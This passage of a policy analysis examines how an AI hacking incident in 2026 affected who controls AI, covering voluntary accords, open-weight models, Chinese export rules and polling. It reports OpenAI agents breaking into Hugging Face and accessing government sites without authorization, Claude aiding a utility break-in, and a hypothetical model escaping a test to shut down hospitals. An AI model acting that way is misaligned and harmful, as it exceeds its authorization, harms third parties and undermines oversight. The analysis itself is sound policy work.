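On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's admission, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review a draft of the testing framework. The June order had already set a deadline of August 1, so the timing does not show that the meeting was a response to the intrusion. The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council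 on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules".

Kahn and Forlini cite a Bloomberg report, published before OpenAI's admission, that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a standards body run by the AI industry. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Amodei supported something similar in August. Such a body could put rule-making in a single organization outside the government.

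The September 29 accord has four steps: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Under the accord, each company's own board would read the audits and decide how to respond.

Trump praised this arrangement as "tremendous self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other".

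The companies have a reason to watch each other, because one lab's accident could bring strict rules for all of them. But the nuclear industry's institute compared companies with each other, whereas the accord's four steps all take place within a single company. The Associated Press notes that the labs were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

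### OpenAI's pauses and the outside review

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company stopped some experiments immediately after the intrusion. It later paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

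The intrusion was only one reason for these measures. OpenAI had also found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be good enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its safety policy.

The improved safeguards did not prevent further problems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models and announced on September 28 that it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI later reported that the training pause had ended on October 1.

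OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, so the pauses were more than symbolic. There was also pressure from within the industry, where 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28 (Willison, 2026). But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Casar and his colleagues had asked on what basis it resumed training, but they had no power to stop it.

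OpenAI also had considerable control over the investigation. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, to examine how its models had behaved. Their review, published on August 26, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two people had assumed (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). According to Casar's summary of the published reports, OpenAI's own security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued each time.

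The reviewers reported findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that they had some independence. But Casar objected that they had only six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had written, and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. Nobody had the kind of authority over OpenAI that federal investigators have over an airline after a plane crash, when they decide what to examine and the airline cannot keep them away from the evidence.

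### How control changed

By early December, no kind of control had clearly moved because of the intrusion.

| Kind of control | What happened after the intrusion | Change so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | OpenAI paused and then resumed training | None that lasted |
| Holding weights | Companies defended open weights, and one promised to publish more | Little, until new weights appear |
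| Making the rules | The White House relied on voluntary measures, and Alabama opened an investigation | A possible small gain for states |
| Running AI without foreign permission | Hugging Face showed the value of a model on its own machines | A better argument for it, but no clear increase |

The last row is unusual because the company that stopped depending on American labs was itself American. It may also need a Chinese company to keep publishing models.

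People who expect an incident to concentrate control can cite the federal testing framework, the accord and the bills in Congress as early steps. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not lead to regulation by itself, but that US policymakers had now experienced several alarming moments in a row. On this reading, control would concentrate over several events rather than after just one.

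The order of events makes this reading less convincing. In June, the government forced Anthropic's best models offline because researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, the government signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI. The government may have had less to act on in July, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had already deactivated. But it used more force before the intrusion than it did openly afterwards. If Jim VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models is correct, the government may have gained influence in secret.

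Someone arguing that the intrusion dispersed control could cite Alabama's subpoena and the campaign for open models. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, some of the world's richest companies were publicly defending open weights, easing advocates' fear that they would have no wealthy supporters in Washington. That support could matter if Congress considers restrictions. It is weaker evidence that the intrusion itself dispersed control, because the open-weight letter had another cause and most of the companies already had a commercial reason to sign. If SpaceXAI publishes its most capable weights, more people will have strong models, but it will still be hard to tell whether the intrusion influenced the decision.

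So far, the outcome best fits the view that an incident changes little. The labs still decide which models to train, how to test them and, in most cases, what to tell the public afterwards. OpenAI became more cautious, and its rivals may have too, but becoming more careful does not mean giving up control. The Alabama investigation is the main challenge to this view, because it could still end in a court order or a settlement.

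### Why this was a weak test

The intrusion did not cause mass public harm, so it did not create the strongest pressures that the other two views rely on. Voters had little reason to demand that the president take charge, and most of OpenAI's customers had no urgent reason to leave. Klonick describes even the victim, Hugging Face's Delangue, thanking OpenAI's team and calling the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing".

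An attack on a public utility would be a better test. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a break-in at Mexico's third-largest municipal water utility, in which the attackers used Claude for much of the technical work. Claude identified a possible way into the systems that control the utility's equipment, although the attackers had not set out to reach them. If an attack like that had cut off the water in a large American city, OpenAI's or Anthropic's promise to pause training would hardly have satisfied the residents. The governor, the president and the company would all have had to explain themselves within hours, and many people might have been injured and ready to sue.

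The intrusion's effects are also hard to isolate because of its timing. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed similar failures within a few weeks, the argument about Chinese models was already under way, and OpenAI reported new problems in September. The accord could be a response to any of these, or to the approaching elections.

Fifteen attorneys general acted after the intrusion even though they identified no resident of their states whom the models had harmed, so they would probably do at least as much after an incident with thousands of victims. Congress's failure to pass a law is much weaker evidence of how it would respond to such an incident, because few voters had suffered anything that a law could have prevented.

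## Would open-weight models stay available after an incident?

Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze the July intrusion because China's Z.ai had already published the model's weights. If an incident disperses control, more organizations will want open-weight models and developers will keep supplying them. If it concentrates control, governments will restrict the supply. If it changes little, developers will publish or withhold the weights of their next models for the business reasons they already have.

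Nobody can recall published weights, but an incident can stop new releases. Without them, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably look as dated in two years as the models of 2024 do now.

### Who makes the best open models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September. Four different Chinese companies made them. On November 4 one of those companies, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became the leading open-weight model. Amazon published Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 1.

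Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it released the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis then scored the model at 55 on its index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and it cost twice as much to use.

### How far they trail

Raschka's estimate that open models are 93 days behind closed ones depends on the day it is made. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score, so the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3.

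Other estimates are higher, especially for hacking. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap is larger on private ones, whose questions are not public.

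| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026, cited by Hedlin | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
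| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's October figure differ partly because they measure different skills, and a good overall score can hide weakness in one skill. They also cover different models. Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 the best open model in October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. This cannot explain an estimate made before the model's launch, but it could keep the gap in cyber capabilities wider than the gap in general capabilities. The effect might not last, since users may be able to restore the skill by fine-tuning.

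The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers prepare their models for the public ones. All these estimates may also understate how far open-weight models trail the labs' best models, because they leave out unreleased models.

Even a model half a year behind the frontier can do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

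### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common form of compression, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes:

3,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes

The weights fit easily on a cheap hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires holding nearly all of them in fast memory at once. An Nvidia H200, a widely used data center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill eleven chips. An owner would probably use two servers with eight chips each, at a few hundred thousand dollars per server. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of perhaps 50 billion parameters, a sixtieth of the size.

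A university or a large hospital group could afford to run an open-weight model for its own staff. Serving many people costs more, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Households have to wait for smaller models to catch up, which Epoch AI found in 2025 took a year or less for models that fit on a consumer graphics chip.

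Everyone else can rent an open model from a company that hosts it. These customers still depend on a supplier, but if one host cuts them off, another can offer the same model. The developer still keeps some influence, since Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba now want a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from their models.

### How many people use them

Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Singapore's national AI program built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Wang cite a March 2026 count of more than 100,000 Qwen variants on Hugging Face, about half the figure Just Security gives, perhaps because the counts were made at different times.

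None of these numbers measures use very well. One company's automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, and many variants have hardly any users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to find out how organizations actually deploy these models. Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated", with many developers competing but a few attracting most users.

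### Why China has kept publishing

China's government and companies both gain from open releases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for this, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to them. Chinese banks and military units can also run the models offline on secret data. A product director at Z.ai said Americans would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so the company had to release open models to enter their market.

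But the Chinese government has considered limits. On July 7, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea to the US order against Anthropic a month earlier, which also arose from concern about hacking.

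Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source". In the same speech, he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, so Webster disagrees with observers who thought the remark about open source settled the matter. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, a day ahead of schedule.

Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile proposed tiered release, with stricter rules for more dangerous models. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would register basic models with the government. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers could not publish technology central to national security, except perhaps within a controlled group.

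### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, China's Commerce and Science Ministries proposed rules that resemble this scheme. The draft would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the tests for large models include training that took 10²⁶ calculations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on certain rankings. Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the size test.

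China's export ban would cover AI that generates malicious code, among other things. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Restricted technology could still leave China with a license. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson explaining how this would work for large models.

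| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They hold weights published earlier | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | License, normally automatic |
| The developer installs the model on their servers | License |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | License, possibly automatic |
| They use it through an app or website | Outside the controls |

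The draft therefore makes it easier to rent China's best AI than to have a Chinese company install it locally. A consultant in Beijing told Reuters that this fits a preference for selling access while keeping the technology in China. A foreign government that wants sovereign AI needs a copy of the model, so it would depend heavily on the automatic license for open releases.

An automatic license may be a formality for now, but it would let the ministry know about each release and give it a procedure it could tighten. Like the railroad clause of 1916, the license requirement could become much more important in an emergency. After an incident, officials might only have to stop granting licenses automatically.

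CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models. Developers have kept publishing so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on the promised date, 19 days after the draft appeared. But the ministries were still taking comments then, and the only rule in force, described in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), required certain transfers to be registered. A better test will come when a developer wants to publish a model of more than 2 trillion parameters under the final rules.

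### What could change the Chinese government's mind

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end open releases, because the Chinese state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to organize. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model is a more plausible cause, since it could expose Chinese systems to the same attack and bring the kind of blame China faced over Covid. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help design a dangerous virus might also alarm China's leaders, although they could respond by requiring stronger safeguards rather than banning publication.

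Chinese officials may also think they can wait to restrict open-weight models. If American labs are half a year ahead, those labs will probably run into new dangers first, and China can watch what happens and block its own next release. A major incident caused by a closed American model could therefore reduce the supply of open Chinese models, even though it would give customers more reason to want them.

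Companies can also stop publishing weights on their own. ByteDance keeps its main models closed. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster attributes to business reasons. It published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8.

### Why the United States has not banned Chinese models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring export licenses for the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempting published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026, discussion in Washington had moved toward banning open models from certain countries or requiring labels that show a model's origin.

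The boldest proposal came earlier, in January 2025, when Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Congress did not pass it. Several states and federal agencies took the narrower step of barring their staff from using DeepSeek on official devices. Supporters of a broad ban then faced powerful opponents in the signatories of the industry's open-weight letter. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models.

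A ban on open-weight models would raise several legal problems. Export law governs what leaves the country, and it generally exempts published information. The law that gives the president emergency powers over foreign commerce protects the exchange of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Some courts have also treated computer code as protected speech, and a developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection.

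The US government may already have a legal tool for controlling weights, though Cheung and Wang conclude that it has none. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules on technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It might be able to use the same rules against American companies that host or sell a Chinese model. Congress could also pass a new law, like the 2024 TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld.

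### The November rule on remote chips

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Compute is the most obvious one. US rules already limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not affect weights that are already published, but it could delay new releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between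 its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely.

By Raschka's method, such a delay would widen the gap. Suppose each new Kimi model is 64 days behind when Moonshot publishes it. If the next release comes six months later, the gap grows to about eight months. If it comes a year later, the gap grows to about 14 months, unless another developer publishes something better in the meantime.

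The rule could also tie Chinese labs more closely to their government. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that scarcity gives Chinese firms more reason to follow the government's priorities, because they depend on it for resources. If the government turned against open release, a lab that needed state-supplied compute would find it hard to object.

### If attackers use an open model

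Suppose criminals take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. The developer could not revoke their access, and families of dead patients would ask why the government had let anyone publish the model. If the developer was Chinese, voters would also accept a ban more readily than if it was American. Much of the distribution of open-weight models runs through Hugging Face and a few large cloud companies, which would probably comply with a ban quickly.

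The opposing argument is that the ban would fail because copies of the models are already widespread. Criminals would keep theirs, as even Amodei accepts, and anyone could download a new one from a foreign website. Hospitals would comply and lose a tool they might need in the next attack, as Hugging Face needed one in July.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. For example, if 1,000 American organizations ran a model, ten of them were criminal, and all the lawful ones obeyed a ban, the number of holders would fall from 1,000 to ten. The criminals would still have the model, but control over AI would be much more concentrated. Developers would also lose 990 users who gave them a reason to publish the next model.

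People may never learn which model the attackers used. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with a provider, unlike the Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025. Unless investigators seize those machines, people might blame AI in general or the hospitals' weak security, which would make it harder to argue for banning open weights in particular.

### Whether a few Chinese developers amount to dispersal

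Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidized equipment with which Chinese companies built Ethiopia's telecom network. Ethiopia found it hard to leave its supplier and needed years to regain some bargaining power, which it did by bringing in a second Chinese supplier. On this view, free weights win customers for China, who then come to rely on everything that goes with the weights.

Some Chinese scholars hope that countries that adopt China's models will also accept its technical standards and rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, writes that this will happen naturally. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in. Users can retrain a model to change its behavior, but many will keep the version they downloaded.

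Unlike telecom equipment, which needs its supplier for repairs and spare parts, a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. A ministry that has installed Kimi on its own servers can also switch to Ergo without replacing the machines. It would have to test the new model and adjust its software, but that probably wouldn't take years.

Control over existing open-weight models has spread to every organization that can afford the hardware, but new models still come from a few developers. The four companies on Hedlin's list are all in the same country, so one government could stop all of them from releasing more.

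Amazon's Ergo makes that less dangerous. By Raschka's figures, it is only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If China closed its models tomorrow, an American successor might catch up within the year, provided Amazon kept publishing its models and the US government allowed it. Without Chinese competition, though, Amazon would have less reason to give its best model away.

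## Conditions under which the response fragments

The supply of open-weight models is only one of several factors that could determine whether control spreads after an incident. The precedents suggest six conditions that make a fragmented response more likely. For each, the table gives a supporting case and the opposite condition, which favors concentration.

| Condition | Why it spreads control | Supporting case | What favors concentration |
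|---|---|---|---|
| The government shares the blame | People want protection from officials as well as from AI | Apple and WhatsApp expanded encryption after the Snowden disclosures | A company or foreign enemy is at fault, so officials can act as rescuers |
| The parties disagree about blame | Each party passes its own remedy where it governs | Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings | Both parties blame the same culprit |
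| Different parties hold Congress and the presidency | Each can block the other's national law | The Democrats' midterm victory upset Republican plans to override state AI laws | One party can pass a national law alone |
| States keep the legal power to act | Companies answer to many rule-makers | All fifty states passed data breach laws while Congress passed no general one | Congress overrides state laws |
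| Customers have usable alternatives | People can leave a supplier that fails them or cuts them off | Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model when closed ones blocked its requests | One supplier is much better than the rest |
| Harm builds up over time | Many local bodies respond separately, because there is no single emergency | Worries about water and electricity led to hundreds of local data center restrictions | One shock harms many people at once |

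Divided government may be the least reliable of these conditions. Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law under both unified and divided government, so disagreement over preemption may matter more. Divided government can also protect existing central powers, as it did for North Carolina's governor during the pandemic.

States would keep considerable power even if Congress overrode their laws on building AI models. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* points out that states are the main regulators of health care, professional licensing, land use and insurance. A state medical board could discipline doctors who relied on an unsafe AI system without a new AI law.

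Harm that builds up slowly may also produce no response. On July 1, 2026, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it considered the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack (locking a victim's data until the victim pays) from start to finish. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says the news barely spread beyond a few specialist outlets. But COVID-19 did its harm over years, and governors still took emergency powers within weeks. Whether people see a sudden emergency may therefore matter more than how long the harm lasts.

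### Whom people blame and whom they trust

After the testing incidents of summer 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain who should be held most accountable when AI systems break into other organizations' computers during internal tests. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14 percent individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14 percent didn't know. The answers might differ in the United States, or for an incident involving a government's own system.

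In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57 percent of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress. Anger at inaction after an incident would probably increase demand for federal rules, though demand might fall if voters were angry at officials for causing the harm themselves.

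Polls on whom Americans trust to control AI seem to contradict each other, partly because the questions differ. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked people to choose between the government and AI companies, while Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered a choice between the federal and state governments. Fox News (2026) let voters assign responsibility to several institutions, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people pick the three they trusted most.

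| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 18–19 | Who should generally have "the final say" in AI safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February 17–March 20 | Who "should take the lead on regulating" AI? | Federal government 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 15–18 | Who should have "a great deal of responsibility" for regulating AI? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
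| Navigator Research | National survey, October | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organization 21%, none of those listed 17% |

Americans seem to want the federal government to oversee AI companies but do not trust it to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measured net trust in institutions to use AI responsibly, which is the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. If an incident involved a government-run system, Americans might stop wanting federal oversight.

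Support for federal or state control depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a poll in which 53 percent of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. When Annenberg asked about "the federal government" instead, Washington led by 37 points. Fox News listed Congress and the president separately in December 2025. The tech industry got 28 percent, state governments 26, Congress 24 and the president 11. The states beat Congress but were well behind Congress and the president combined, who got 35 percent.

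Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the results of a survey of US adults from February 17 to 23. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Yet when Verasight asked about "the government" in general, 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans gave it the final say over AI companies. A president personally tied to an incident could quickly lose the support that Democrats give to government in the abstract.

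Verasight also told a random half of its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed transferring 50 percent of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 percent with the name and 69 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. Opinions on AI may therefore not yet depend much on which politician is speaking. But Republicans and Democrats increasingly differ in their views of the companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

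Few people want to leave the decisions to AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

Independent experts were popular in Navigator's poll. Relying on them would concentrate control if one national agency appointed them all, but disperse it if states, insurers and courts each chose their own.

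### Four invented incidents

The table gives a rough guess at how each of four hypothetical incidents would affect the United States and countries that use American or Chinese models.

| Incident | Building frontier models | Holding weights | Making the rules | Running AI without foreign permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government system causes deaths | Little change | Little change | More hands | Slightly more hands |
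| A lab's model disables a hospital network | Fewer hands | Unclear | Fewer hands, though states can sue | More hands if Washington cuts off foreign users |
| Attackers use an open-weight model to kill thousands | Fewer hands | Fewer hands | Fewer hands | Fewer hands as models age |
| Many moderate incidents happen in a year | Slightly fewer hands | Little change | More hands | Little change |

In the government case, a federal agency uses AI to set drug doses in veterans' hospitals, and a faulty update kills 200 patients. Staff had warned their managers, so officials can't easily present themselves as rescuers. Congress bans this use of AI, and several states restrict similar systems in other hospitals. A few foreign health ministries that were considering the same system look for one they can run themselves. But officials could shift the blame to the system's supplier, and Congress could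 stop at banning this one use, much as it did with phone records after the Snowden disclosures.

Suppose a lab's model escapes from a test and shuts down forty hospitals in three states. Both parties can blame the same company, and the president has a good reason to act at once. In Verasight's survey, 81 percent of adults supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act could gain enough support to pass. Smaller labs might also struggle to pay for complying with the new security rules. Control over weights could tighten or loosen, because some legislators would fear putting more powerful AI in everyone's hands, while hospitals would want models for their own defense.

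Families and state attorneys general would still sue the lab, so the national government would not control the whole response. If the government also cut off foreign users, as it did in June, hospitals abroad would have reason to look for another supplier.

The attack with an open-weight model is the most likely of the four to concentrate control. Officials could blame the attackers, the developer and perhaps a foreign government without admitting much fault of their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent already worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Washington could ban American companies from hosting the model, which would reduce the number of lawful holders, and Beijing could stop granting automatic licenses for new releases.

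In the last case, thirty AI failures hit banks, school districts and water utilities over a year. Each costs a few million dollars and injures a handful of people at most. Some states pass laws, others sue, and insurers raise their prices until a few small developers give up. Congress holds hearings, but the pressure at any one time is never enough to force it to act.

Public concern can still grow in such a year. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Inflation and the cost of living was still far ahead, at 61 percent. Data centers and the labs' own warnings probably contributed to the rise, so we can't attribute it to the incidents alone.

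A year of moderate incidents might also make a national law easier to pass. Claims Journal reports that in October, Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to report cases in which their tools had taken unintended actions. From January, the committee leaders will be able to compel testimony. They could have evidence and a bill ready by the time a worse incident happens.

### A calculation with invented numbers

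Several things have to go right for control to disperse, and multiplying their chances shows how quickly the odds can fall. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that Congress passes no AI statute within a year of an incident. If it passes none, suppose there is a 0.8 chance that states act and no court finds that existing federal law preempts them. The chance that rule-making disperses is then:

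0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Capability here means the ability to hold and run strong models. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that open weights stay available and, if they do, a 0.4 chance that many buyers switch to them. The chance that capability disperses is then:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

If a severe crisis cut the chance of congressional inaction from 0.7 to 0.3, the chance that rule-making disperses would be only 0.24. If the loss of a popular closed model raised the chance of switching from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance that capability disperses would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

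The same change has more effect when made to the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding 0.1 to the chance that buyers switch raises the probability that capability disperses by 0.05, while adding 0.1 to the chance that weights stay available raises it by only 0.04. This difference is small, so it matters more which of the two an incident could change most. A mass attack with an open-weight model, for example, might cut the chance that weights stay available to 0.1. The probability that capability disperses could then be at most 0.1, however eager buyers were to switch.

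The rule-making estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that any federal statute would prevent dispersal. If a new statute had a 0.5 chance of letting stricter state laws stand, and there were again a 0.8 chance that states would pass such laws, the 0.3 chance of a statute would add 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12 and raise the total to 0.68.

A single federal law could restrict both the states and open weights, so we can't multiply the chance that rule-making disperses (0.56) by the chance that capability does (0.2) to find the chance that both do. Whatever the connection between them, the chance that at least one disperses is between 0.56 and 0.76. Someone could therefore expect some dispersal after an incident and still think it unlikely that strong models would spread.

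### How dispersal can reverse

Congress can override a patchwork of state laws with a single law. In September 2003, California passed a law against junk email that let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Companies that sent marketing email wanted a single national rule, and in December Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act. It overrode most state laws on commercial email, including the main parts of California's, before California's law could take effect on January 1. States kept their power to punish deceptive messages.

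Something similar could happen with AI after several years of state laws, especially if companies would accept fairly strict federal rules in exchange for uniformity. Pew's figures suggest that Democrats' distrust of federal regulation may last only while a Republican is president. If a Democrat wins in 2028, some of the people now defending state laws might prefer a national agency. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who won a Senate seat in November, has already campaigned for an independent agency that could police AI companies.

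Mergers can reverse the dispersal of model-building. In 1984, the US government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly and created seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced these to three, and one of them had bought what was left of AT&T and taken its name. In a hypothetical market of five AI labs with 20 percent each, the effective number of labs is 5. If four of them merge in pairs, the shares become 40, 40 and 20 percent, which lowers the effective number to about 2.8.

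A large company can absorb a rival without buying it. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid to license its technology. Inflection, which had been building its own frontier models, stayed in business but turned to serving corporate customers. Antitrust officials can try to stop such deals, but after an incident they may hesitate to block the rescue of a failing lab, particularly if hospitals or the military depend on its models.

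The rising cost of compute can also reduce the number of labs without a law or a merger. Suppose ten developers can each afford a $1 billion training run, and the cost of a competitive run doubles every year. After three years it is $8 billion, and perhaps only three of them can still pay. The others can keep improving older or smaller models but no longer compete at the frontier. Public money or more efficient training methods could allow some of them to keep competing.

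If mergers and rising costs left only a few labs, users would still have existing open-weight models, but those models would matter less as the labs built better ones.
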